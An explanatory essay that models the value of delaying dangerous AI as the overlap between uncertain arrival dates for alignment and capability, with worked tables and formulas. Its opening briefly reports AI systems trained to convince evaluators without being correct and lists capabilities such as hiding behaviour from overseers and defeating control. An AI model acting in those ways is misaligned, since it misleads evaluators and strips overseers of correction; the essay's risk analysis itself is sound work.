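# How uncertainty about the arrival of AI alignment and of dangerous AI changes the value of a year's delay

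## Two uncertain dates and what a delay does to them

Alignment is both the goal of making artificial intelligence (AI) systems act as people intend and the field that pursues that goal. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science that draws on more than 100 experts, defines alignment as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. A misaligned system tends to act against them, and it can acquire that tendency without anyone writing a faulty instruction. In one experiment the report describes, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. In another, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at finding correct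 answers. Alignment in general remains an open scientific problem.

An agent that misses a coin harms nobody, but the same kind of failure is worrying in a system that people can no longer correct. "Dangerous capability" here means the level of ability at which a misaligned AI could cause a catastrophe, above all a lasting loss of human control. Bengio and colleagues say the abilities that would matter most are hiding behaviour from overseers, planning and acting autonomously in complex environments, and defeating attempts to regain control. Experts disagree about which combination or level of these would suffice. Some think human extinction is a plausible outcome, while others think AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch the problem in time. The value of a delay is a question only for people who take the danger at least somewhat seriously.

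The order of the two events matters a great deal. If developers have a reliable alignment method in use when AI reaches the dangerous level, the powerful system does what they intend. If the system comes first, they may get no second attempt. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, explain this using a simple picture from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches capable humans across all cognitive work.) A developer has a "safety range", the highest capability it can handle safely, and a "capability frontier", the highest capability it has reached. Safety research raises the range, general AI research raises the frontier, and development is safe as long as the range stays above the frontier.

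If researchers build human-level AI before they know how to align it, they may have little time to align it before more powerful AI appears. Metaculus' *AI safety and timelines*, a 2022 essay on a website that pools its users' forecasts, reports that forecasters there put a 50% chance on less than six months passing between the first AGI and a system at least as good as the best humans at any task. A later Metaculus median for a similar question is about 28 months, which weakens the evidence for so short a window. In Metaculus' *Will the control problem be solved*, the median forecast among 212 forecasters is a 1% chance that people solve the control problem (alignment plus other ways of keeping AI in check) before "weak" AGI exists. Weak AGI is a lower bar than AI able to cause a catastrophe, so the chance of alignment arriving in time could be a good deal higher.

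This is why people are interested in slowing AI development. Gan (2026) reports in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has argued that slower capability gains could allow an extra year or two for alignment and testing.

### The dates, the gap and the rule

The *alignment date*, A, is the date when a method that keeps dangerous AI systems safe is found and in use, which may be never. The *capability date*, C, is the date when AI first becomes able to cause the catastrophe if it is not aligned. The *gap*, G, is A minus C, in years. If alignment arrives in 2033 and the dangerous capability in 2030, G is 3 and alignment comes three years too late. If alignment arrives in 2028 instead, G is −2 and alignment comes two years before it is needed.

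In this model, catastrophe happens if and only if A, the date alignment arrives, is later than C, the date dangerous AI arrives. The closest published version is tsvibt's blog post *The benefit of intervening sooner*, which compares the date a plan for preventing disaster is complete with the date AGI would cause the disaster, and examines what people gain by starting the plan earlier. An earlier start makes A earlier and a delay makes C later, so a year of either reduces A − C by a year.

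A *pure delay* moves the capability date later by a fixed time and leaves the alignment date where it was. So a pure delay of one year lowers G by exactly one, whatever G was before, and the result depends on where G started:

- If G was zero or less, alignment was going to be in time anyway, and the delay changes nothing.
- If G was more than one year, alignment is still late after the delay, and the catastrophe still happens.
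- If G was above zero but no more than one year, alignment was going to be late and is now in time.

A delay has value only in the last case. "Value" here means the percentage points by which the delay lowers the probability of catastrophe. It excludes the downsides of delay, such as later medical advances.

### Describing a date that nobody knows

Opinions about A differ widely. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* describes how the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he thinks current strategies will be enough, but the article argues that some of the biggest problems remain far from solved. C is uncertain too, so we need a range of possible values for each date, with a probability on each value, instead of a single number. The few terms this requires are easiest to explain with an invented example in which A is equally likely to be any year from 2027 to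 2036.

| Term | Meaning | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution | How likely each possible date is | 10% on each of the ten years |
| Density | Probability per year at a given point | 10% per year from 2027 through 2036, zero elsewhere |
| Median | The date with half of the probability on each side | The end of 2031 |
| Percentile | The date with a stated share of the probability before it | The 20th percentile is the end of 2028 |
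| Standard deviation | The typical distance from the average (the square root of the average squared distance) | About 2.9 years |
| Independence | News about one date leaves the odds on the other unchanged | Learning that C is 2028 leaves A at 10% for each year |

The same terms describe real forecasts. In April 2022, Metaculus forecasters gave AGI about a 50% chance of arriving by 2037 and more than a 25% chance of arriving before 2030, so their median was about 2037 and their 25th percentile was before 2030. The median had been 2043 when work on the essay began, which suggests that no one should be very confident in such a date.

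The density of the alignment date also explains an early guess at the value of delay. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) assumes a 50% risk of existential catastrophe if someone had created superintelligent AI that year. It also assumes that each further year of alignment research lowers the risk by about one percentage point, so the problem takes about 50 years to solve. This amounts to an alignment date with a density of 1% per year for the next 50 years, with the other half of the probability on worlds where the first such system would already have been safe. A year's delay then lowers the risk by one percentage point, as long as superintelligence arrives within those 50 years. The paper presents both inputs as very uncertain. The value of the year equals the assumed density, so a different belief about the alignment date would have given a different value.

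### A worked example

In this example, the alignment date is still the invented one, with a 10% chance for each year from 2027 to 2036. The capability date is independent of it and has a 20% chance for each year from 2028 to 2032. If both dates fall in the same year, alignment counts as arriving in time.

Five possible capability dates and ten possible alignment dates give 50 combinations, each with a probability of 2%. If the capability date C is 2028, alignment is in time if it arrives in 2027 or 2028, which are two of the ten possible dates. For C = 2029, three of the ten are in time, and so on up to six for C = 2032. A one-year delay adds one more year in which alignment would arrive in time for each capability date.

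| Capability date | Alignment in time, no delay | Alignment in time, one-year delay | Alignment date that the delay rescues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 2029 |
| 2029 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 2030 |
| 2030 | 4 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 2031 |
| 2031 | 5 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 2032 |
| 2032 | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 2033 |
| All | 20 of 50 (40%) | 25 of 50 (50%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |

Without the delay, alignment has a 40% chance of arriving in time, and the chance of catastrophe is 60%. With a year's delay, both are 50%, so the delay lowers the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points.

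Every rescued alignment date in the right-hand column is exactly one year after the capability date in its row. Those five combinations are all the cases with G = 1, and they account for the whole gain. In the 20 combinations with G at zero or below, the delay adds a year of safety margin that isn't needed. In the other 25, the delay makes alignment one to seven years late instead of two to eight, which has no value in the model.

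The size of the gain does not depend on how ties are counted. If a tie counted as late, alignment would be in time in 15 of the 50 combinations, or 30%, and a year's delay would raise that to 40%. The gain would still be 10 points, but it would come from the five combinations in which the two dates coincide.

The gap ranges from −5 to 8 years. Its median (the *median gap*, m) is 1.5 years, halfway between the 25th and 26th of the 50 combinations ranked by gap. Its standard deviation (the *spread*, σ) is about 3.2 years, more than for either date alone, because it combines the uncertainty about A and C.

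### When both dates are certain

If the dangerous capability were certain to arrive in 2030 and alignment in 2031, a one-year delay would reduce the probability of catastrophe from 100% to zero.

That value disappears if the alignment date moves by a year in either direction. If alignment arrives in 2030, it is in time without the delay. If it arrives in 2032, a one-year delay is too short to help, though adding a second year would then secure the full value.

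Reasoning from best guesses alone gives the wrong value for a delay. In the worked example, the medians of the two distributions are 1.5 years apart, which would imply that a one-year delay is useless and a two-year delay solves the problem. With the full distributions, one year gives 10 points and two years give 20. The gain is the probability that alignment would otherwise arrive too late, but by a gap the delay is long enough to close. When the dates can fall on any day, and not just in whole years, this probability comes from the overlap between two densities instead of a count of combinations.

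### What the model simplifies

The rule is crude on purpose. Its main simplifications are these:

- Alignment is an event. On one date nobody has a working method and on the next everybody uses it, whereas safety that builds up gradually needs a different kind of model.
- The threshold is sharp. AI is harmless before C and able to cause the catastrophe from C onwards, although experts cannot say where such a line would lie.
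- The delay does not slow safety work. A stays put while C moves.
- Late alignment always ends in catastrophe. tsvibt makes the same assumption and advises scaling the results down for the chance that something else prevents the disaster. If late alignment led to catastrophe only half of the time, the 10 points in the worked example would become 5.
- The two dates are independent. A breakthrough that speeds up all AI research could bring both forward together, and then they would not be.
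- Other dangers stay out of the count. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point to misuse of aligned AI and to wars that countries start to stop a rival from getting AGI first, neither of which an alignment method removes.

The assumption about safety work is the one most open to dispute. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing to build AGI, set out the case against it fairly. Alignment researchers need powerful systems to study, since results on weaker ones may not carry over, and powerful systems may themselves do much of the alignment research. Slowing frontier development would then slow alignment as well. They reply that if development runs twice as fast, safety researchers have only half as long to use systems at each level of capability before stronger ones replace them. That is a good reason to think that slower development narrows the gap, but it does not show that A stays exactly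 where it was. If a one-year delay in C also pushed A back by five months, the gap would shrink by seven months instead of twelve.

The effect of a pause depends on what it stops. Gan compares two designs. In one, a laboratory stops both capability and safety research and devotes all its computing power to its customers. If all alignment work stopped like this, A would be delayed as much as C, and the chance of being in time in the worked example would stay at 40%. In the other design, safety research receives the computing power that capability research had used. Gan's scenario has the laboratory normally spending half of its computing power on capability research and 5% on safety, so the switch would raise the safety share to 55%. Alignment would probably arrive earlier, and a year's pause would shrink the gap by more than a year. A pure delay, in which safety work continues at its old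 pace, lies between these designs. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a study of agreements to restrain AI, also assumes that safety research can continue while capability research stops.

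## What one more year buys: the overlap of the two distributions

A few lines of algebra can replace the count of combinations in the worked example, and they show what makes a year valuable.

### From the gap to the overlap integral

A pure delay of d years turns every gap G into G − d, so with the delay in place catastrophe happens only when G is above d. The value of the delay is the difference between the two probabilities:

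P(G > 0) − P(G > d) = P(0 < G ≤ d)

This holds for a pure delay of any length and for any beliefs about the dates.

If the delay d is only a few weeks or months, the density of the gap G hardly changes between 0 and d, so the probability that G lies in that range is roughly d times the density at zero, f_G(0). Dividing by d gives f_G(0), the *marginal value of delay*, which is the probability per year that the two dates coincide.

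Few people have a direct opinion about the gap. They have opinions about the two dates, with densities f_A and f_C, and the density of the gap at zero follows from these in four steps:

1. The chance that the capability date falls in a short interval dt around some date t is f_C(t) dt.
2. If it does, the delay helps only if alignment arrives within d years after t. For a small d, that chance is about f_A(t) × d.
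3. If the dates are independent, the chance of both is the product, f_C(t) × f_A(t) × d × dt.
4. Adding this up over all dates t and dividing by d gives the value per year of delay.

marginal value of delay = ∫ f_A(t) f_C(t) dt

This is the *overlap integral*. A date adds to it only if both events are reasonably likely around that time. Years before alignment can exist and years by which dangerous AI has almost certainly arrived add nothing. Probability on "never" also adds nothing, because it belongs to no date. If someone thinks there is a 40% chance that nobody ever solves alignment, f_A sums to only 60%, and the overlap integral is 40% smaller than it would be without that doubt.

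For a long delay, the exact formula replaces f_A(t) × d with the probability that alignment arrives between t and t + d. If F_A(t) is the probability that alignment has arrived by date t, the value of the delay is ∫ f_C(t) [F_A(t + d) − F_A(t)] dt.

The overlap integral is symmetric in the two densities, so it also gives the marginal value of bringing alignment forward. It does not measure whether speeding up alignment is easier than holding back dangerous AI.

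### An example with bell curves

Suppose the capability date follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on 2030 with a standard deviation of 3 years, and the alignment date independently follows one centred on 2040 with a standard deviation of 6 years. These invented numbers represent a familiar kind of pessimist, who expects dangerous AI fairly soon and alignment about a decade later.

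The table shows both densities at two-year intervals, in percent per year, and what each date contributes to the overlap integral.

| Date | Capability density | Alignment density | Product (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5.5 | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| 2028 | 10.6 | 0.9 | 0.10 |
| 2030 | 13.3 | 1.7 | 0.22 |
| 2032 | 10.6 | 2.7 | 0.29 |
| 2034 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 0.22 |
| 2036 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 0.10 |
| 2038 | 0.4 | 6.3 | 0.02 |

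The last column adds up to 0.97, and each row covers two years, so the total is about 1.9 percentage points per year of delay. The exact integral, which includes the tails, is 1.96 points.

Normal distributions allow a quicker calculation. The difference of two independent normal variables is also normal, so the gap has a median of 10 years and a standard deviation of √(3² + 6²), about 6.7 years. Its density at zero is again 1.96% per year.

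The first full year of delay lowers the probability of catastrophe from 93.2% to 91.0%, or about 2.2 points. This is slightly more than 2.0 because the density rises as the gap goes from zero to its median of 10 years, so the twelfth month of delay reduces the probability more than the first.

The product column peaks at 2032, between the capability distribution's centre at 2030 and the alignment distribution's centre at 2040. The product of two normal densities is also a bell curve, and its centre is the average of their centres, each weighted by one over its squared standard deviation. The capability date gets four times the weight of the alignment date, so the centre is (4 × 2030 + 2040) / 5 = 2032. The product's standard deviation is about 2.7 years, so roughly two thirds of the value of a short delay comes from worlds in which both events happen between mid-2029 and late 2034.

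For this pessimist, a short delay helps only in unusual worlds, where dangerous AI arrives about two years later than they expected and alignment about eight years earlier. Somebody who wants the delay to make a difference should plan for those worlds and not for the most likely one, in which dangerous AI arrives around 2030 and alignment is far from ready.

The example's capability curve wrongly puts about 14% of its probability on dates that had already passed by October 2026. Less than 3% of the value comes from those dates, and removing them and rescaling both curves would raise the marginal value by roughly 0.3 points.

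### Why a year has a ceiling

If the arrival dates of AI alignment and dangerous AI are independent, a year's delay cannot reduce risk by more than the largest probability that either date's distribution assigns to any 12-month window.

If the capability date is c, a year's delay helps only if alignment arrives in the 12 months after c. The probability of that is at most the probability that alignment arrives in its most likely 12-month window. The value of the delay is an average of such probabilities over all values of c, so it can't exceed that limit either. Similarly, if the alignment date is a, the delay helps only if dangerous AI would have arrived in the 12 months before a, so the value also can't exceed the probability that dangerous AI arrives in its most likely 12-month window. Both limits apply, so the smaller one is the ceiling.

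In the example with bell curves, the capability date has a 13.2% chance of falling in its likeliest 12 months, and the alignment date has a 6.6% chance of falling in its own. A year's delay therefore can't raise the chance that alignment arrives first by more than 6.6 percentage points. The actual gain is a third of that, because dangerous AI will probably arrive while alignment is still unlikely. The gain would reach 6.6 points only if dangerous AI were certain to arrive in mid-2039, just before the likeliest year for alignment.

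The worked example with whole years does reach its ceiling of 10 points, because every alignment date that the delay could change from too late to in time lies on the flat part of the distribution. For any flat density, the value per year of delay is the height of the flat part times the probability that the other date falls within it.

The ceiling is a useful check on strong claims about delay. If no single year has more than a 5% chance of bringing a solution to alignment, one year of pure delay cannot remove 20 percentage points of risk unless the date of that solution and the date of dangerous AI are linked.

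### A plan that starts sooner

In 2022 tsvibt, whose name is Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, derived the same kind of integral for starting a plan against AI ruin at time s₁ instead of a later time s₂. His notation can confuse a reader here, since he uses A for the date of AI ruin, which is C in the present notation. With the letters changed, and with X for the number of years the plan takes once it has begun, his result is:

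benefit = ∫ f_X(x) [F_C(x + s₂) − F_C(x + s₁)] dx

If the plan takes x years, it is complete at x + s₁ after the early start and at x + s₂ after the late one. The early start matters only if ruin would have come between these two dates, and the bracket gives the probability that it would. The integral averages this probability over how long the plan might take. The result equals P(0 < G ≤ d), with d = s₂ − s₁ and an alignment date of s₂ + X.

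His rule of thumb is that starting n years sooner reduces the risk by about f × n, where f is the yearly probability of ruin around the time the plan would finish. His shortest answer is that starting n years sooner reduces the risk by something like n/2 or n/3 percentage points.

To get numbers, he imagines a plan that first creates a method for amplifying human intelligence and then sets the amplified people to work on alignment. For 20 years after the method exists, they have no chance of success. They then have to complete ten stages of research in sequence, each taking two years on average, so the plan takes 40 years on average. The chance of AI ruin is 5% in each year that it has not yet happened, so the median date of ruin is less than 14 years away.

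He computed the results numerically, but a constant yearly risk also allows an exact answer. The chance of avoiding ruin for t years is 0.95^t, which is 0.358 for the first 20 years of the plan. Each research stage of uncertain length multiplies the chance by 1 / (1 + 2λ), where λ = −ln 0.95 = 0.0513, so ten stages multiply it by 0.377. The chance that the world lasts as long as the plan does is 0.358 × 0.377, or 13.5%. Starting the plan s years from now multiplies this chance by 0.95^s.

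| Start of the plan | Risk removed, as tsvibt prints it | Exact formula |
|---|---|---|
| In 5 years instead of 10 | 0.023 | 0.0236 |
| In 5 years instead of 15 | 0.042 | 0.0419 |
| In 10 years instead of 15 | 0.018 | 0.0183 |
| In 10 years instead of 20 | 0.032 | 0.0324 |

The figures agree, except that the first should round to 0.024. In the first row, a plan that starts in 5 years has a 10.4% chance of finishing in time, and one that starts in 10 years has an 8.1% chance. The difference of 2.4 points over five years is about half a point per year, and the last row gives about a third of a point per year. The n/2 and n/3 come from these two rates.

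Most of these worlds are lost before the plan is complete, whenever it starts, and the value lies in the few that last. For a plan that starts in 5 years, the product of the two densities centres on a date about 43 years from now, and with a 5% yearly risk only about one world in nine survives that long. The pattern is the same as in the example with bell curves, but stronger.

It also explains why the gain from starting in 10 years instead of 15 rises from 0.018 to 0.031 (the exact formula gives 0.0314) when tsvibt lowers the yearly risk from 5% to 3%. The lower risk makes ruin less likely in any given year, but it also more than doubles the chance that the world survives long enough for the plan to matter, from 13.5% to 30.1%.

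He lists several reasons to think his numbers are too high. His assumptions about the amplified researchers are optimistic and imply a 93% chance that they solve alignment within 50 years. Bringing a plan of this kind forward by 5 or 10 years may also be unrealistic.

### Two measures that are easy to confuse with it

The best-known statistical measure of how far two distributions overlap is the overlapping index, which differs from the overlap integral. Pastore and Calcagnì (2019), in *Measuring Distribution Similarities Between Samples*, define it as ∫ min[f_A(t), f_C(t)] dt, the area under both curves at once. It runs from 0, for distributions that share no values, to 1, for identical ones. They use it to compare groups in psychology, for example the exam scores of male and female students.

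The index measures how similar two distributions are and has no unit, whereas the overlap integral is a probability per year. For the bell curves centred on 2030 and 2040, the index is about 0.25. Reading that as 25 points of risk removed by a year of delay would overstate the effect more than twelvefold. Two identical bell curves always have an index of 1, but their overlap integral is 9.4 points per year if the standard deviation is 3 years and 0.94 if it is 30 years.

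Two other measures, Morisita's and Pianka's, come closer because they contain the integral of the product of the densities. Both are among the five listed in *On Inference of Weitzman Overlapping Coefficient in Two Weibull Distributions* (Eidous and Magableh, 2024). But both divide the integral by a term built from each density multiplied by itself, so identical distributions score 1 however spread out they are, and the information that matters for a delay is lost. For the bell curves, Morisita's measure is 0.28 and Pianka's is 0.29.

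Reliability engineering offers a better comparison. Engineers treat a part's strength and the stress on it as two random variables, and the part fails when stress exceeds strength. *Shiha Distribution* (2026), a paper on a new probability distribution, gives the standard definition of reliability as the probability that strength exceeds stress. For independent variables, this is the integral of the density of strength times the cumulative distribution of stress. The capability date C corresponds to strength and the alignment date A to stress, because the world is safe when C is at least as late as A. The reliability of the pessimist's world, meaning the probability that it is safe, is 6.8%.

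A delay corresponds to making every part slightly stronger, and the overlap integral is the rate at which reliability then rises. This rate is different from how often parts fail. Similarly, a world with a 93% chance of catastrophe and one with a 7% chance can have exactly the same marginal value of delay. Swapping the centres of the two bell curves gives such a pair.

### If the two dates are linked

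The overlap integral multiplies the two densities, which assumes that the arrival dates of alignment and dangerous AI are independent. tsvibt makes the same assumption and calls it a simplification for building intuition. There are good reasons to doubt it. In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock*, AI speeds up capability research as it improves. If it also speeds up alignment research, the two dates will tend to come early together or late together. The same model also includes an opposite effect, because capability research and safety research share chips. A laboratory that moves chips from safety to capability brings dangerous AI nearer and delays alignment.

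When the dates are linked, the marginal value of delay is still the density of the gap at zero. What changes is how to calculate it. Instead of multiplying two separate densities, one needs the joint density, which gives the probability of each pair of dates, and has to add it up over the pairs in which both dates are the same. For the spread of the gap there is a simple formula:

σ² = σ_A² + σ_C² − 2ρσ_Aσ_C

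Here σ_A and σ_C are the standard deviations of the two dates, and ρ is their correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that is positive when the dates tend to move together. In the example with bell curves, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the spread of the gap from 6.7 years to 5.2. Whether this raises or lowers the value of a year's delay depends on how far the median gap is from zero.

The ceiling does not hold when the two dates are strongly linked. Suppose the capability date is equally likely to fall anywhere in the 2030s, and alignment always arrives exactly six months after it. Neither date has more than a 10% chance of falling in any 12 months, so the ceiling for independent dates would be 10 percentage points. But if a year's delay moves only the capability date, alignment then always arrives six months before it, so the delay is worth 100 points.

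That last condition is the difficult one, because two different stories would produce those same forecasts. In the first, money and talent flowing into AI set the pace of both kinds of research, and alignment happens to finish second. A law that holds back dangerous systems for a year then gives alignment time to finish first. In the second, alignment takes another six months because researchers need the dangerous system to test their methods on. The law then holds back alignment by a year too, and the delay is worth nothing. We can't tell from forecasts of the two dates, however good, which story is true, because the stories differ in what a delay would do to alignment research.

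### If alignment can only follow capability

In the second story, the fixed-lag objection, alignment always comes L years after dangerous capability, so delaying that capability leaves the gap at L years.

Few people believe in a completely fixed lag, but a partial one is plausible. If each year of delay in C pushes A back by some fraction k of a year, the gap shrinks by only 1 − k years, and the marginal value of delay is (1 − k) times the density of the gap at zero, which is zero when k is 1. If each year of delay sets A back five months, k is 5/12, and the value in the bell-curve example falls from 2.0 points per year to about 1.1.

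AI companies' plans give the objection some support. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher at about human level and use it to align more powerful systems. They note that this plan may be obsolete, since OpenAI disbanded the team behind it in 2024. Google DeepMind's approach to safety also relies on future AI to improve human oversight or even make it unnecessary. If only plans like these can work, most of the alignment research cannot happen until very capable systems exist.

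Even so, the objection has less force than it seems to, because the systems that alignment researchers need may not be the ones that can cause a catastrophe. Suppose AI becomes good enough to be useful for alignment research 2 years from now and dangerous 4 years from now, and that alignment takes 3 years of work after the useful systems appear. Alignment then arrives in 5 years, one year too late. The effect of slowing down depends on when the delay happens:

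| Policy | Useful systems (years from now) | Dangerous systems | Alignment | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Two-year pause starting now | 4 | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| Two-year pause once useful systems exist | 2 | 6 | 5 | −1 |
| Half speed from now on | 4 | 8 | 7 | −1 |

A pause that starts now is useless, as the objection predicts, because it postpones the useful systems along with the dangerous ones. The same pause started two years later prevents the catastrophe, because it delays the dangerous systems while researchers keep working with the useful ones. Halving the speed of development also works, for the reason Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give: the time between useful and dangerous systems grows from two years to four.

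So the disagreement is about how long the period between useful and dangerous systems is, and whether a delay would fall within it. Someone who thinks researchers can learn much only from systems that are nearly dangerous will expect that period to be short and easy to miss. *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes a takeoff of 18 months at full speed, ending in AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If useful systems appeared at the start of such a takeoff and dangerous ones at its end, researchers would have 18 months to work with the useful systems, and a one-year pause during the takeoff would extend that to 30 months.

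The table also assumes that alignment always takes three years of work, and there is little evidence for any such number. Gan points out that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the hazard of catastrophe. Until someone does, k is a matter of judgement, and people who agree about both dates can still disagree by a factor of two or more about what a year of delay is worth.

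## What happens when both dates become more uncertain

Forecasts of advanced AI are much less certain than the single years people quote from them suggest. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord forecasts the arrival of AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned, a milestone close to the capability date, C. His median is 2038, but his 80% interval, which leaves out a 10% chance at each end, runs from 3 to 100 years from now. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for expecting advanced AI soon, has an 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050 for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Ord thinks everyone should hold a broad distribution, because smart and informed people keep disagreeing and nobody has good grounds for dismissing most of them.

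Beliefs about the alignment date, A, are even less well supported. *Safety timelines* (2022), a post from Apart Research, describes a meeting in London where fourteen people drew their forecasts for AGI on a whiteboard and then tried to do the same for alignment. Very few of them had thought about a date for alignment before, and those who gave one ended up at 2037. The post represents this as a normal distribution centred on that year with a standard deviation of 10 years, and a footnote says the curve is only for illustration.

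Uncertainty about both dates carries over to the gap between them. The formulas, tables and proof below are derived here from the gap model and are not published results. The closest published remark is tsvibt's comment that acting sooner doesn't matter much if the chances of ruin are very spread out through time, which holds only for some beliefs about the dates.

### The spread at which a year is worth most

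Suppose the gap G follows a normal distribution with median m and spread σ. Write φ(z) for the standard normal density, the height of the bell curve z standard deviations from its centre:

φ(z) = e^(−z²/2) / √(2π)

It is 0.399 at the centre, 0.242 one standard deviation away and 0.054 two standard deviations away. The marginal value of delay is the density of the gap at zero. Zero lies m/σ standard deviations from the median, and a curve σ times as wide is also σ times as low, so

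marginal value of delay = φ(m/σ) / σ

To see what more uncertainty does, differentiate with respect to σ while keeping m fixed. The slope of φ(z) is −zφ(z), and with z = m/σ the result is

φ(m/σ) × (m² − σ²) / σ⁴

Only the bracket can change sign, so the value of a year rises with σ while σ is smaller than |m|, the distance of the median gap from zero, and falls once σ is larger. It peaks at σ = |m|, where it equals 0.242/|m|, or about 24/|m| percentage points per year with m in years. If the gap is normally distributed with a median of 5 years, a year is worth at most about 4.8 percentage points, however uncertain the dates are.

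Widening the curve moves probability away from the centre, which lowers the density near the centre and raises it farther out. If zero is far from the median, widening the curve therefore raises the density at zero at first, then lowers it once the curve is so wide that zero is close to the centre relative to its width.

For the pessimist with the two bell curves, whose median gap was 10 years and whose spread was 6.7 years, more uncertainty would still raise the value of a year's delay. That value is 1.96 points now and would be 2.4 if the spread were 10 years. A correlation of 0.5 between the dates narrows the spread to 5.2 years and lowers the value to 1.2 points.

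### The same year under five degrees of uncertainty

The table gives the marginal value of delay, in percentage points per year, for two people. The first expects alignment and dangerous AI to arrive at the same time (m = 0), and the second expects alignment to arrive ten years after dangerous AI (m = 10). The last column gives the second person's chance of catastrophe without a delay. The first person's is always 50%.

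| Spread σ (years) | Value of delay, m = 0 | Value of delay, m = 10 | Chance of catastrophe, m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19.9 | about 0 | almost 100% |
| 5 | 8.0 | 1.1 | 98% |
| 10 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 84% |
| 20 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 69% |
| 40 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 60% |

With a spread of 2 years, the value of a delay depends almost entirely on the median. The first person expects the two dates to be close together, so a short delay has a good chance of changing their order. For the second person, a delay could help only if the outcome fell five standard deviations from their median, so its value is less than a ten-thousandth of a point.

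At 5 years, the first person has lost more than half of that value, because in many of their scenarios the two dates are now several years apart, and a short delay doesn't change which comes first. For the second person, the dates falling close together is now a two-standard-deviation event, unlikely but no longer negligible.

By the second person's estimates, a year's delay is most valuable when the spread is 10 years. At that spread, alignment arrives in time without any delay in about one in six of their worlds, and worlds in which it arrives slightly too late are as common as a normal curve with this median allows.

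When the standard deviation is 20 years, the value of a year's delay is falling for both people as uncertainty grows. Their medians differ by ten years, which is only half a standard deviation, so the disagreement makes little difference to that value.

When the uncertainty in both dates reaches 40 years, the difference almost disappears. Either person gains about one point from a year's delay, even though one expects alignment on time and the other expects it a decade late.

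*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* also gives a figure of one percentage point a year. tsvibt describes a similar case, which he calls implausible, in which ruin has a 1% chance of arriving in each of the next 100 years. In that case, starting a plan a year sooner lowers the risk by about one percentage point, provided the plan is almost sure to take less than 100 years.

### Holding the risk fixed instead of the median

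In the right-hand half of the table, greater uncertainty also lowers the second person's chance of catastrophe, from almost 100% to 60%. This is because a wide curve around a ten-year gap puts a lot of probability on alignment arriving early enough to prevent one. Many people hold more firmly to their probability of catastrophe than to a median gap, and for them the effect of uncertainty is simpler.

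If the gap is normally distributed, the probability of catastrophe depends only on the ratio m/σ. If that ratio stays fixed, so does φ(m/σ), and the value of a year's delay is proportional to 1/σ. The value therefore has no peak and always falls as uncertainty grows. At an 80% chance of catastrophe, a year's delay lowers that chance by 5.6 percentage points if σ is 5 years, and by 1.4 points if σ is 20 years.

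*Safety timelines* compares its illustrative curve for alignment with the Metaculus forecast for "weak" AGI, and calculates a 58.73% chance that alignment comes first. Even with that probability held fixed, the value of a year's delay depends on how uncertain the AGI date is. Assuming a roughly normal distribution for the gap between the two dates, a year's delay would add 3.9 percentage points to the chance of success if the AGI date were certain, 2.8 points if it had a standard deviation of 10 years, and 1.7 points if it had one of 20.

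### A cap that does not need a bell curve

A normal gap with a median of ten years gives at most 2.4 points per year. A different shape can do better, but only up to a limit. For any gap whose distribution is symmetric and has a single peak, the marginal value of delay is at most 1/(2|m|). The proof takes three steps:

1. The distribution is symmetric around m, so the density at 0 is the same as the density at 2m, which lies equally far from m on the other side.
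2. The density has a single peak, at m, so everywhere between 0 and 2m it is at least as high as it is at 0.
3. The probability between 0 and 2m is therefore at least 2|m| × f_G(0). No probability can exceed 1, so f_G(0) is at most 1/(2|m|).

At m = 10, the cap is 5 percentage points a year. A gap equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20 years reaches the cap exactly, while a normally distributed gap reaches at most a little under half of it.

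The cap also holds for a full year of delay, which helps only if the gap is between 0 and 1 year. The probability that the gap is between 0 and 10 years is at most half, and the first of those ten years is the least likely, so its probability is at most 5%.

This gives a quick test for claims about delay. Someone who expects alignment to be 25 years late, and is about equally uncertain in both directions, can't expect a year's delay to add more than 2 points, however unsure they are. This limit depends on the symmetry. Suppose 40% of the probability lies on gaps between 0 and 2 years, 10% on gaps between 2 and 10 years, and the rest is spread thinly beyond 10. The median gap is ten years and the distribution has a single peak, but a year's delay is worth 20 points. Such lopsided beliefs are common among people who think alignment might take decades.

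### The wider uncertainty dominates

If the two dates are independent, the spread of the gap is √(σ_A² + σ_C²). Because the formula squares the uncertainties before adding them, the larger one has a disproportionate effect. If σ_A is 20 years and σ_C is 5, the squares are 400 and 25, so the capability date contributes only about 6% of their sum.

| σ_A | σ_C | Spread of the gap | Value of delay, m = 0 | Value of delay, m = 10 |
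|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 20.6 | 1.94 | 1.72 |
| 20 | 1 | 20.0 | 1.99 | 1.76 |
| 10 | 5 | 11.2 | 3.57 | 2.39 |

Reducing the uncertainty about when dangerous AI will arrive from 5 years to 1 would be very hard, but it would raise the value of a year's delay by 0.05 points. Halving the uncertainty about when alignment will arrive nearly doubles that value if both are expected at the same time.

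Better forecasts usually move the median as well as narrowing the range, but moving the median doesn't change the value of a year's delay much either. Suppose the evidence that narrows the capability date to a standard deviation of 1 year also shows that dangerous AI will come five years sooner than expected. The median gap between dangerous AI and alignment grows from 0 to 5 years, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 50% to 60%, but the value of a year's delay only falls from 1.99 percentage points to 1.93.

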